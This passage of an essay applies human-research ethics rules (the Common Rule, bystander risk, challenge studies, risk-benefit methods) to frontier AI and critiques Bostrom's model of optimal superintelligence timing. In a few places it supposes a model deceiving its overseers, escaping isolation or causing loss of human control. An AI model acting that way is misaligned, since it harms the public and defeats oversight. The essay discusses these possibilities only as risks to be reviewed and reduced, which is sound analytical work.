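The Common Rule sets out the duty to reduce risk at 45 CFR 46.111(a)(1), just before the risk-benefit criterion. Researchers must use procedures that fit "sound research design" and do not expose subjects to unnecessary risk. Where appropriate, they should use procedures that subjects are already undergoing for diagnosis or treatment. For example, if patients in a cancer trial already give blood every week, researchers should take their sample during the same blood draw.

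According to the National Academies appendix, the health department proposed in 1979 to require "the safest procedures" consistent with sound design. The current wording is a little looser. A researcher may use a slightly riskier procedure for a good reason, such as a more accurate measurement.

The need for a sound design also limits how far a committee can reduce risk. Halving the dose would make the blood-pressure trial safer, but if the smaller dose is too weak to change anyone's blood pressure, the volunteers bear the remaining risk for nothing. *Research Risks*, a University of Nevada, Reno manual updated in June 2026, makes the same point about enrolling too few people to show an effect. It also suggests several safeguards. Researchers can exclude people whom the drug is especially likely to harm, keep trained staff nearby for emergencies, and check the data as they come in so that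 they can stop the trial once it has answered its question. In a trial where neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the drug, each patient can carry a card naming someone who can find out.

An AI company can take similar steps, such as testing a model on isolated machines before connecting it to the internet, or releasing it to a few hundred users before releasing it to everyone. It is harder to say which risks are unnecessary, because that depends on the aim. If the aim is to sell the most capable model on the market, almost any risk that comes with capability is necessary. The requirement works better for a narrower aim, such as finding out whether a model can fill in web forms. A reviewer of the tests that led to the false murder tip in Philadelphia would have asked whether they could use stored copies of the webpages instead.

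### Describing a risk

To judge a drug's risks, a review committee needs to know what kind of harm the drug might cause, how likely and severe the harm would be, how long it would last, whether it is reversible and who would suffer it. The University of Nevada, Reno has its reviewers compare a one-in-10,000 chance of blindness with a one-in-10,000 chance of severe stomach pain, and minor anxiety in one participant out of 10,000 with minor anxiety in one out of five. The university does not give the answers, and a reviewer could reasonably call the risk of blindness minimal because it is so unlikely, or more than minimal because blindness is so severe.

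Some harms come from the design of a study rather than from any procedure. A patient who stops her usual medicine to join a trial and then receives a placebo may get worse. Psychological harm can pass quickly, keep returning or become permanent. A breach of confidentiality can lead to someone being fired or prosecuted.

A useful description of the blood-pressure drug's risk might be that one volunteer in fifty will faint within three hours of the dose and recover in minutes. This description also suggests keeping the volunteers at the clinic for those three hours, which protects them and any pedestrian one of them might otherwise hit by fainting at the wheel.

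Two of the gravest AI risks are usually called "misuse" and "loss of control", but these names don't describe what could happen. A reviewer could describe misuse in some detail by asking who would use the model, against whom, and how much more harm they could do with it. Loss of control over a future system is much harder to describe because there are no records of past cases from which to estimate its probability, though some people have given estimates.

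### Counting only what the research adds

The reviewer has to make two comparisons with different baselines. She works out how much risk a study adds by comparing what would happen to the subjects in the study with what would happen to them outside it. She decides whether the added risk is minimal by comparing it with the risks of ordinary life, but the Common Rule does not specify whose ordinary life to use.

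SACHRP (2011), the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting research subjects, proposed judging whether a risk is minimal by comparing the harm "introduced solely by the research" with the familiar experiences of the general population. It thought that using the subjects' own lives as the standard could distribute risks unjustly. Under that standard, a researcher could expose miners to a hazard and call it minimal because their work is already dangerous, even if the same hazard would be far from minimal for librarians.

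When an AI company estimates the harm from releasing a model, it can fairly subtract harm that would have happened anyway. If a scammer would have written the same letter with a rival's chatbot, the release added nothing to that fraud. But this reasoning fails when several companies use it at once. If five companies release similar models in the same month, each can argue that scammers would have used the other four models anyway and conclude that it added almost nothing, even though the five releases together added a great deal. The comparison with ordinary life has a different weakness, because as people get used to more AI fraud, the next model's contribution will look more ordinary.

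### The long-range effects exclusion

Under the Common Rule, boards are not to count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among the risks they review. The 1979 proposal did not limit this exclusion to long-range effects, according to the National Academies text. The final wording therefore leaves room to argue that a harm that follows quickly from a finding is not excluded.

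In a July 2011 notice, when it was considering changes to the Common Rule, HHS said it understood the exclusion to mean that boards should evaluate risks to individual subjects. They should not consider whether a group or institution might object to a study because it would dislike the results. If economists want to interview workers about the effects of a higher minimum wage, for example, a board should not try to protect employers or unions from findings that may annoy them. The department asked the public whether boards read the provision this way and, if not, whether it needed clarifying. In support, it cited Zachary Schrag's *Ethical Imperialism*, a history of how ethics review spread to the social sciences. The 2017 revision did not clarify the provision.

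Some boards seem to misread the provision. The University of Nevada, Reno's manual reverses it, listing long-range effects, including effects on public policy, among the things that a board must consider. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research*, a case study of research on exposure to toxic chemicals, lists the treatment of policy effects among several points on which boards may not be following the regulations. Two examples cannot show how common the mistake is, but they suggest that reviewers find it unnatural to ignore what will happen when people use the results.

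The best argument for the exclusion is that a board has no neutral way of deciding which findings are harmful. A reader of a blog run by PRIM&R, an American association for people who work in research ethics, recalled a discussion at one of its meetings. It convinced the reader that some board staff would regard research as harmful if it could support gun control. Other staff would presumably think the same of research that could support the opposite view. The exclusion bars both groups from blocking a safe, methodologically sound study because of what its results might lead to.

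Boards themselves have doubted their competence to make such judgments. According to *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research* (Evans, 2025), HHS's draft medical privacy rule would have let boards approve the use of patients' records without consent only if the research was important enough to justify the intrusion. Many boards replied that they felt unqualified to balance public and private interests or to judge consistently which lines of research matter to society. HHS weakened the requirement in 2000 and dropped it in 2002. Evans adds that ideas that look misguided today may turn out to be right, and that the US Constitution may limit the government's power to choose what scientists study.

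She nevertheless thinks the present rules protect the public poorly. Regulators assumed that research with personal data could affect only the people whose data went into it, so anyone who declined to take part was safe. That assumption is no longer true, and may never have been. Scientists can learn about a small tribal community from a few of its members. A study that links brain scans to school performance could lead teachers to write off children who were never in the study as "small-brained".

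Elisa Hurley, writing as executive director of PRIM&R, argues against the exclusion as it applies to AI research. She argues that a system trained on records from an unequal society will reproduce that inequality in its decisions. People also often cannot tell how the system reached a decision, which makes the fault hard to find and correct. She asks whether the regulations should change, or whether separate bodies should review the social effects, as one at Stanford now does for AI projects seeking funds. In her view, academic freedom is compatible with asking scientists to take some responsibility for how others use their work.

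Hurley's argument is strongest when the research produces a tool rather than a finding. When a board asks whether a program for ranking patients will put the wrong ones last, it is checking whether a device works, and people with opposite politics could agree on the result. This differs from blocking a study of hospital waiting times because the board dislikes the likely answer, which is censoring a fact. A frontier model is much more like the program than the study. The boards' worry about competence still applies, though, because predicting what millions of people will do with a general-purpose model is much harder than checking a ranking.

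### Bystanders

Research often puts bystanders at risk, such as the pedestrian in the path of a participant who faints while driving. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* points out that a researcher who changes something in a home to improve the residents' health may endanger occupants who never enrolled. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* gives the example of a participant who carries a location tracker while traveling with an undocumented immigrant. The tracker could expose the companion to legal trouble, but a review board may never consider that risk because the companion is not a subject.

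History explains much of this gap. The Common Rule grew out of a long series of measures to protect individual subjects from harm, as HHS observed in its 2011 notice, and the scandals behind those measures involved people whom researchers had used in their studies. It is also easier to get consent from thirty named volunteers, and to let them withdraw, than to do the same for everyone who might cross the road near one of them. Under the reporting rules HHS (1981) adopted, a board may still have to report harm to a bystander even if it had no duty to weigh the risk of that harm beforehand.

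Bioethicists have thought hardest about risks to bystanders in challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. A volunteer could infect a bus driver, who could infect many others. According to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (Steel, 2026), American regulations set no specific limit on such risks and do not require the bystanders' consent. Steel reports an objection by Holly Fernandez Lynch, who finds this hard to reconcile with the equal moral standing of subjects and bystanders. If their standing is equal, and subjects' health needs a committee's protection, then bystanders' health needs it too.

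A commissioned report on proposed Zika challenge studies held that risks to third parties are reasonable only if researchers can reduce them to "near-zero", because third parties generally cannot know about the risks, protect themselves or consent. Researchers can get close to this by isolating volunteers until they are no longer contagious and by excluding pregnant women, whose unborn children the infection could harm. But isolation is a real burden on the volunteers, as *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* acknowledges. If some risk to third parties remains, health officials can test local cases to see whether the study's strain has spread.

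People disagree about how much a small added risk matters where the disease is already common. In interviews for *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies*, an African scientist thought people would be comfortable with a study that added little to the existing danger and used a strain that available drugs could treat. A researcher from a high-income country stressed unlikely but severe outcomes. Both views can be right, since the scientist was talking about the typical case and the researcher about the worst one.

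Another response is to permit the risk if the people exposed to it consent. Steel notes that writers have raised community consent for xenotransplants, which put animal organs into patients and could introduce an animal virus into the human population. Macer has argued that researchers who release genetically modified insects should get the consent of anyone the release might affect. Steel thinks that individual consent cannot be a general requirement, because nearly every clinical trial affects outsiders, if only by making it harder to park near the hospital, and a single refusal could therefore stop almost any study. He also gives an example in which two people's vetoes conflict. If he drives, he slightly endangers pedestrians, and if he stays at home, he very slightly raises the chance that his floor will collapse on the neighbor below. He has to do one or the other, so the pedestrians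 and the neighbor cannot all have the right to forbid the risk he poses to them.

Steel's argument defeats a universal veto, but it is weaker against the near-zero standard for grave risks. Nearly everyone both imposes the risks of driving and benefits from driving, under rules the community has made, whereas the bus driver gets no comparable benefit from the challenge study nearby.

Policy on dangerous pathogens directly addresses risks to the public. American oversight of "dual use research of concern" covers biological research whose results or products someone could misapply to cause serious harm. Its reviewers therefore consider the kind of effect that the Common Rule excludes from a review board's responsibility. Hurley calls this oversight a notable exception and an interesting model. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on experiments that make a pathogen more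 harmful or more transmissible. It called for guidance to federal agencies on suspending funding for dangerous experiments of this kind, at least until a new policy replaced the 2024 one. The order defines the research it covers by its possible consequences for society, so it can apply to experiments without human subjects.

### Four AI harms under these rules

An AI company might pay a woman to coax violent stories out of a model, and she might start having nightmares. If the company is also studying its testers, perhaps to learn what sort of person finds the most flaws, she is a research subject and her distress is a familiar psychological risk. A reviewer could ask how often such distress occurs and whether it lasts, and could require shorter shifts and the right to skip a topic. If the company is studying only the model, she is a bystander under the Common Rule, though she has at least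 agreed to the work and can stop.

Damage that a model does during testing, for instance by breaking into a stranger's server, is a bystander risk rather than a long-range effect. It comes from carrying out the test, not from applying what the testers learn. The precautions from challenge studies carry over well to this risk. Developers can isolate the model as researchers isolate an infected volunteer, and watch for signs that it has escaped. They could also adopt the near-zero standard, since the owner of the server is no more able than the bus driver to know about the test or guard against it. However, a model may behave differently in isolation, so the developers might learn less about what it would do in the world.

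Misuse after release is harder to classify. A pensioner who loses her savings to a swindler using a chatbot is not a research subject, and releasing the model may not be research at all. Suppose, though, that a university team on a federal grant builds a model, studies how people use it and then publishes its files. The team could argue that misuse of the files is a long-range effect of its research and so falls under the exclusion. The wording makes that doubtful, because the swindler is using a product rather than applying knowledge, and he may start within an hour of the release. But even if the exclusion does not cover the pensioner's loss, the criterion leaves it out because it counts only risks to subjects.

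The exclusion closely fits loss of control over a later, stronger model. A company might learn a better training method from a model it trains this year, then use that method two years later to build a system that escapes human control. Everyone on earth could be at risk, but a board reviewing this year's project would have to leave that possibility out because the harm would come from applying knowledge gained in the research. The case is different if this year's model escapes, because the danger then comes from the project itself and the people exposed are bystanders. Whether the exclusion applies is less clear if this year's model does much of the work of building its successor, because the stronger system is then partly a product of the project under review.

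A board would therefore count the larger harms less. The tester's nightmares count in full if she is a subject. The break-in would count only as a problem to report afterwards, and the fraud and the loss of control would not count at all. In medicine this is tolerable because trials are small and someone else deals with what comes later. A board that approves a trial with thirty volunteers need not predict what the drug would do to thirty million patients, because the FDA will decide, after further trials, whether the company may sell it. How well the exclusion works therefore depends on how well another body handles the risks the board leaves out.

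Deleting the exclusion alone would not bring the largest AI harms into the review, because the criterion would still cover only risks to subjects. Extending it to everyone at risk would bring them in, but boards would then have to make the kind of forecast that many of them have said they are unqualified to make. Keeping both limits is also a problem, because the Common Rule does not limit the benefits in the same way. A board may count the importance of the knowledge a project is expected to produce, and much of that importance lies in what people will later do with it. A company could therefore claim credit for the diseases that a stronger model might one day help to cure, while the board ignored the chance of losing control of the same model. The reader who wrote to PRIM&R suggested that boards could avoid this within the existing rules by treating the importance of knowledge as negative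 when its foreseeable use is to hurt people.

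## Deciding which benefits count

Once a committee has decided which of a study's risks are necessary, it asks what good the study could do and for whom. It does not count everything a subject or sponsor would call a benefit.

### Direct benefits, payment and knowledge

A direct benefit comes from the intervention under study. For example, the new drug may prevent a stroke in a patient with high blood pressure who takes it in a later trial. *370. Assessing Reasonableness of Risks in Relation to Benefits*, from the University of Nevada, Reno, lets the university's committee accept a risk of serious side effects when a study tests a treatment for a life-threatening illness. The committee must also consider the alternatives, since a patient who could get an equally good treatment from her own doctor gains little by joining. Investigators must not exaggerate how much the treatment might help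 her.

Other benefits come from taking part, whatever the study is testing. A volunteer may get a fee, a free health check or more of a nurse's time than usual. Committees normally leave these out when they weigh risks against benefits, and the FDA's guidance on payment treats money as a recruitment incentive rather than a benefit. If committees counted payment, a sponsor could make almost any risk reasonable by raising the fee. A trial with a one-in-100 chance of kidney failure might fail review if it paid volunteers $500 but pass if it paid them $500,000, even though it was no safer or more informative.

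The philosopher Alan Wertheimer rejected this practice in *Is Payment a Benefit?* (2013), arguing that committees that care about subjects' interests and choices should count payment. The fee is often a healthy volunteer's main reason to join, so a committee that ignores it may misjudge whether joining is good for her. This argument is persuasive for people who can turn the offer down. It gives much less reason to count payment when a company mails everyone in a city a check and then exposes them to a risk they cannot refuse.

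With fees left out, only the importance of the knowledge can justify a study like the one on thirty healthy volunteers. If committees refused all such studies, doctors would have to give new drugs to sick people without first testing them on healthy people. The University of Nevada, Reno warns reviewers against dismissing the importance of knowledge, and says they need not stop competent adults from joining a minimal-risk study that promises only minor benefits. But if a study carries a significant risk of serious impairment, the university's committee may insist on some benefit to the individual participant.

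The university also tells reviewers not to count as benefits the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge from a single study. A reviewer who followed both this rule and the university's manual on risks would count distant harms and ignore distant benefits, the reverse of what the Common Rule allows. The rule on benefits is hard to apply literally, because knowledge of a drug's side effects matters only if doctors later use it. A workable version would count what a study will probably establish and the next use of that finding, but not a cure that depends on ten further discoveries.

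### Whether research has to be valuable to society

The Common Rule does not specify how important the knowledge must be. Many bioethicists hold that research on people is unethical unless it has social value. Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, of the US National Institutes of Health, made this the first of seven requirements in *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (2000). They argued for it on the grounds that money for research is limited, and that researchers exploit people if they expose them to risk with no prospect of benefit to society. On their account, a study lacks value if its hypothesis is trivial, it repeats what others have already proved, or its results are unlikely to reach anyone.

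In *The Social Value Requirement Reconsidered* (2015), Wertheimer doubted both reasons. The point about limited money has little force when a company spends its own. As for exploitation, a volunteer who understands the study and is paid well may be getting a fair deal even if the study is useless to everyone else. If a cosmetics company pays people to compare two shades of lipstick, society gains almost nothing, but the company doesn't seem to have wronged anyone.

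In *For the Common Good* (2022), Alex John London focuses on research as a shared social undertaking more than on the bargain between researcher and volunteer. In his view, research should produce the knowledge that a community's institutions need to protect everyone's basic interests. Participants share these interests, and researchers may not sacrifice participants' interests for the findings. On this view, it matters a great deal whether hospitals, schools or regulators can use what a study finds, so a discovery that one firm keeps to itself would do little for the common good.

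The disagreement about lipstick hardly affects frontier AI. Wertheimer's doubts depend on a volunteer who has agreed to take part and receives something in return, whereas bystanders have not agreed and receive nothing in return. If any benefits can justify a risk to bystanders, they must be benefits to society or to the bystanders themselves. London's account also requires that some institution be able to deliver the benefit to the people who bore the risk, a condition AI companies rarely discuss.

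### The benefits of a frontier model

A tax adviser who uses a model to draft her letters in half the time benefits from it. If she is a subject in a study of that model, a committee could count this as a direct benefit, but only to the extent that the model improves on the one she would otherwise have used. Free access in exchange for joining the study would be more like a fee. Neither helps people harmed by others' use of the model, such as a pensioner whom a swindler uses it to cheat.

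An AI company's revenue goes to its staff and investors, so a review committee would not count it as a benefit, just as it would not count a drug company's profits. This would hold even if the AI company spent part of the revenue on safety research. A drug company may spend its profits on developing its next medicine, but a committee would still judge the current trial by what that trial can achieve.

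Knowledge about AI safety is the benefit that best fits the research rules. If a company learns how a model deceives its overseers and shares the finding, other developers can guard against the same behavior, and everyone exposed to their models is a little safer. Emanuel, Wendler and Grady's point about unshared results applies here, because a finding the company keeps secret makes only its own models safer. A reviewer would also ask whether the company needs to release the model to learn this. If tests on isolated machines would give the same answer, the knowledge doesn't count as a benefit of the release.

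Medical and scientific advances may be the largest benefit. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) describes Anthropic head Dario Amodei's vision as a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade. Future patients would receive most of this benefit, if they could afford the treatments. A committee could easily count the expected findings of a particular project, such as using a model to search for a tuberculosis drug. It would be much harder to count the general promise that a model will speed up medicine, because that depends on many later studies that nobody has designed yet.

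Companies and governments also say that they must keep ahead of a rival. The benefit of staying ahead goes to the company or to citizens of its country, and people in the rival's country may be worse off. The research rules have no category for this kind of benefit. A company could argue that its lead reduces risk, because the world would be in more danger if a less careful developer led. But every company can make that argument about the others, and they cannot all be the most careful.

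In most of these cases, many of the people at risk do not benefit. A company that wants to justify a very high risk must therefore argue that the people at risk are the same people who benefit.

### Bostrom's surgery argument

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher formerly at Oxford, is well known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that people alive today could gain from accepting a high risk of extinction to develop superintelligence. He doesn't define the term precisely, but it means AI that far exceeds human abilities. He argues that everyone alive today will die anyway if nobody builds it, and that about 170,000 people already die every day. He therefore rejects critics' comparison of building it to playing Russian roulette, which he thinks wrongly treats doing nothing as safe.

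Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without an operation, she can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying on any given day. Bypass surgery might kill her at once, but if it succeeds, she will have many more years in better health. She can rationally accept a much higher risk of death in surgery than she would on an ordinary day. In research ethics terms, this comparison treats the whole population as patients with a prospect of direct benefit rather than as bystanders.

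His simplest model assumes a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. If it goes well, medicine abolishes aging for everyone. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and he measures those interests in years of life. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, if all goes well, she has 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises her expected years of life when

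(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The arithmetic is correct, but both inputs are rough. Bostrom gets 40 by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. He gets 1,400 from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. Someone who always faced that rate would live about 1/0.0007 years on average, or slightly over 1,400. A better estimate of the 40 would hardly change the threshold, which would still be about 96% with 50 years left.

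The 1,400-year figure matters much more. If superintelligence raised the number of years people could expect from 40 to only 60, the threshold would drop to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom also allows for life to be better after the launch, multiplying the years before and after by quality weights, *q*₀ and *q*₁. If the yearly death rates before and after are *m*₀ and *m*₁, the general threshold is 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀). If life became twice as good but only 20 years longer, people could gain from accepting a risk of up to 67%.

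### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone an operation in the hope of finding a better surgeon. Bostrom therefore adds a model in which safety work gradually reduces the risk while people go on dying of other causes. It is worth waiting another year as long as the safety gained is worth more than the lives lost in that year. If *p* is the risk at the start and *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work shrinks it, the best time to launch is

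*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if this gives a number below zero.

Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If safety work removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best choice under the formula is to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk so little. At 5% a year, the best wait is about nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to 32%. If the risk halves every year, the best wait is about four years, and the remaining risk is about 3%. An early launch is best when progress is very slow or very fast, and the longest waits are best at rates in between. In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is less than ten years.

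The formula probably understates the case for a short delay to remove a large risk, because it assumes that people die at a constant rate of one-fortieth, or 2.5%, a year. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, but the formula counts many of those deaths in the first few years. With safety progress of 5% a year, the formula supports waiting only while the risk is above 32%. At the actual death rate, it would support waiting until the risk fell to about 12%, although that threshold would rise as today's population aged.

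Bostrom tries several other refinements, which lengthen the delays somewhat but don't overturn the general result. Caring less about the distant future favors waiting, unless life after the launch would be so much better that impatient people want it soon. Valuing the thousandth year of life less than the fortieth also favors waiting. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even with $10,000 added.

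He then separates the time before anyone can build such a system from a pause between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. Very rapid progress might last for weeks or months, followed by perhaps a year of fairly fast progress and then a long slowdown. On these assumptions, the best pause often lasts some months or a few years. It can even be worth building the system sooner in order to pause then, a policy he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a version with safety tests, the decision-maker launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. He assumes the tests can identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

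The benefit varies widely from person to person. An 85-year-old with cancer may not live through a ten-year delay, while a healthy child loses little by waiting and could lose most of a lifetime if the launch goes wrong. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore move faster. He rejects the view that a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more, which would favor the young and longer delays. He argues that extra years seem unattractive in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which he assumes superintelligence would relieve.

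Bostrom is wary of pauses in practice. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push the work into military programs or secretive countries, or become permanent. A government moratorium carries more of these risks than a pause in which a leading company uses its lead for extra precautions, because the company's pause ends when a competitor catches up. A reviewer could therefore check a company's claim about staying ahead of a rival by asking how much of its lead it has committed to use for safety. Bostrom thinks that current leads are a few months at most, and that it is unclear who is ahead.

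He also writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström sees this as a way to escape responsibility for a reckless conclusion, and points out that under some versions of the model, the best choice is to launch immediately at a 95% risk. In the basic timing model, that happens only if safety work removes less than about 0.06% of the risk each year, as it might if nobody knew how to make the system safer.

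### Whether the patient would agree

The heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation. Häggström objects that Bostrom writes nothing about consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. Bostrom has answered a similar criticism by saying that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the odds, and that one can study what would serve people's interests without settling who should decide. This is a fair defense of the calculation, but it also limits what the calculation can justify, because a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs her even if the odds are excellent.

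The patient may also care about things other than how long she lives. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He rejects the possible reply that people misunderstand their own interests, which he considers an especially dangerous kind of paternalism. Bostrom thinks people's wishes for each other roughly cancel out. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. This argument leaves out concern for people who have not been born.

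In *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, an interviewer objected that if AI kills everyone, no more people will be born. Bostrom answered that he has been very concerned with that, but that this paper asks what would be best for the people who exist now. He has told other critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view. He adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations.

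That last point shows that people give the future less weight than the present, but they probably do give it some. If everyone alive became infertile but otherwise lived out a happy life, few people would regard this as a minor loss, even though nobody would die any sooner. Even a modest concern for the future changes Bostrom's results considerably. In the example with a 50% starting risk and 5% yearly progress, people who were willing to give up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of later generations could wait about 22 years instead of nine, which would reduce the risk at launch from 32% to 16%. Binder's earlier *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept higher risks.

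Another objection draws on a footnote where Bostrom says the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Imagine a procedure that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years per person, more than the 40 they would otherwise have, so the procedure is worthwhile under the simplest model. Nearly everyone would call it an atrocity. Yet it is arguably better than a 97% chance of killing everyone, since the survivors could have children and humanity would continue. Someone who rejects the certain killing and cares at all about the future seems to have good reason to reject the gamble too.

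Bostrom answers that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that it would be highly misleading to read this as showing which risks are acceptable. He also suggests that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to the very unequal outcomes of such a lottery. The first answer is right, so nobody should quote the 97% as a permissible risk. The second is weaker when the question is what a company may do, because a company that launches a system is doing more than allowing technology to progress. The third does distinguish the lottery from the shared gamble of a launch, but it is less clear that it makes the gamble better, since the outcomes are equal mostly in the sense that everyone would die together.

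A committee would have further doubts about whether the benefit is real. A heart surgeon can point to the results of earlier operations, but no patient has received a therapy that abolishes aging. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reports that Bostrom stresses that the estimate is hypothetical and has no clinical evidence behind it. A committee must also consider other treatments. Bostrom accepts that if medicine could slow aging without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer for a safer launch. He treats this as a variation on his main model and does not estimate how likely it is. Someone who thought such medicine quite likely within thirty years would see the launch as much less urgent.

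The model also assumes that everyone who survives gets the benefit. If only one survivor in ten got the treatment and the rest lived as long as before, the average would be 176 years and the threshold would fall from 97% to 77%. Any risk would be a loss for a person who knew she would never get the treatment. The model also excludes outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the system. Bostrom counts the possibility that a hostile superintelligence would leave people alive as a reason to tolerate a higher chance of building one, but whether it is a reason depends on how those people would live.

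Even if all these doubts were answered, the argument would apply only to launching a superintelligence that can cure aging. A company that wants to release next year's chatbot cannot claim 1,400 years of life for each person as a direct benefit of that release. If the company argued that the chatbot is a step toward the cure, a reviewer would have to count only a share of the benefit, and also a share of the risk from the later steps.

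## Weighing the risks against the benefits

Once the committee knows which risks the study cannot avoid and which benefits count, it must decide whether the risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits. The Common Rule gives no method for deciding this, but bioethicists have proposed several. These differ mainly in what they let a committee weigh together, such as the benefits of one procedure and the risks of another. They were designed for medical trials, where it rarely matters whether a committee looks at the risk to each person or at the expected harm to everyone, but for frontier AI that choice can change the verdict.

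### Component analysis

Most trials combine treatment with procedures that serve only the research. In an example from *Does benefit justify research with children?*, a trial of a new painkiller for children with cancer also includes scans that have no bearing on their care. If a committee weighed the trial's total benefits against its total risks, it could approve a dangerous and pointless scan because the drug was promising.

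Charles Weijer and Paul Miller's component analysis, which builds on work by Benjamin Freedman, prevents this by judging each procedure separately. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) describes the steps. The committee first asks which procedures might directly benefit the participants. The painkiller might, so it has to meet three conditions. Expert practitioners must honestly disagree about whether it is better than the usual treatment, a state Freedman called clinical equipoise. Giving the drug must be consistent with competent care, and its risks must be reasonable in relation to the good it might do the children.

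The scans cannot help the children, so the committee asks whether their risks are as low as sound design allows and reasonable in relation to the knowledge they will produce. Because children are vulnerable, the scans must also pose no more than a minor increase over minimal risk. The committee can approve the trial only if every procedure in it is acceptable.

The main objection is that committees cannot always tell which procedures are treatment. An extra blood test may serve the research but occasionally reveal an illness that a doctor can treat. Sorting procedures is harder still in trials that give something to a whole town or school, and *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* says it is unclear whether component analysis applies to them. *The Ottawa Statement*, a set of guidelines for such trials, counts every part of the program under test as treatment,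 even if the program offers education rather than medicine. Committees that follow it must also consider effects on society as a whole.

A model release also bundles several abilities. A company might defend a release by saying that the model drafts letters and helps to find drugs, but the model can also give detailed help to someone breeding a dangerous virus. Under component analysis, the company would have to justify that last ability separately. If the company could block it without weakening the others, their benefits would not justify leaving it in. But a model's abilities are harder to separate than a pill and a scan, because some of the biology used to find drugs can also be used to make poisons.

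### The net risks test

David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed an alternative, the net risks test, which does not require reviewers to sort procedures into therapeutic and nontherapeutic ones. A net risk is the part of a procedure's risk that its possible benefit to the participant does not make up for. For example, an experimental drug has no net risk if it is as promising as the usual treatment and no more dangerous. When researchers do a spinal tap only to collect fluid, all of its risk is net risk because the participant has no prospect of benefiting from it.

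The committee first has the researchers reduce the risks of every procedure. It then judges each procedure separately. If the possible benefit to the participant makes up for the risk, the procedure is acceptable. If not, the committee asks whether the net risk is low enough and whether the procedure's social value justifies that risk. Finally, it totals the net risks that each participant would face, since small risks from several procedures may add up to a large one.

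*Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* explains that in ordinary care, a doctor should not give a patient anything that poses a net risk. Researchers are allowed to, so a committee has to determine whether a study poses a net risk and, if it does, estimate how large that risk is.

Wendler and Annette Rid later expanded the test to seven steps, beginning with a check that the study has enough social value to be worth doing. A later step lets the benefits of one procedure justify the net risks of another, which component analysis forbids, so a study might again use the benefits of a painkiller to justify a scan whose risks outweigh its own benefits.

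Defenders of component analysis replied in *Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007) that the test fails all five criteria that a rival method should meet. One criterion is that the method should explain how doctors may offer their own patients a place in a trial. The test does have difficulty with this, because a doctor who owes her patient the best available care cannot easily explain why she is inviting him to accept a net risk. For AI, the more serious weakness is that the test requires net risks to be "sufficiently low" without defining how low. Someone who never uses a model may get nothing from its release, so nearly all of her risk is net risk, and whether the release passes the test depends entirely on what counts as "sufficiently low."

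Bernabe and colleagues object that both methods mix up four tasks: describing the risks and benefits, judging how much each matters, changing the study to improve them, and making the final decision. They would separate these tasks and use tools from decision research. As an illustration, they score a hypothetical new psychiatric drug and a standard one on six factors, including grave side effects, suicidal thoughts and dosage, and give each factor a weight. The new drug gets 276 points and the standard drug 296. If a reviewer cut the weight on secondary psychological problems from 1 to 0.4, the new drug would come out ahead, 252 to 248. Two reviewers can use the scores to see exactly where they disagree, though the scores don't prove that either drug is better.

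### Comparing research with accepted risks

Reviewers can also judge whether a risk is low enough by comparing it with the risks of activities people already accept. *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research* (Rid, Emanuel and Wendler, 2010) describes a four-step procedure for doing this. Reviewers list the possible harms and place each on a seven-level scale from negligible, such as a bruise, to catastrophic, such as death. They then estimate how likely each harm is and compare that likelihood with the chance of an equally bad harm from an accepted activity.

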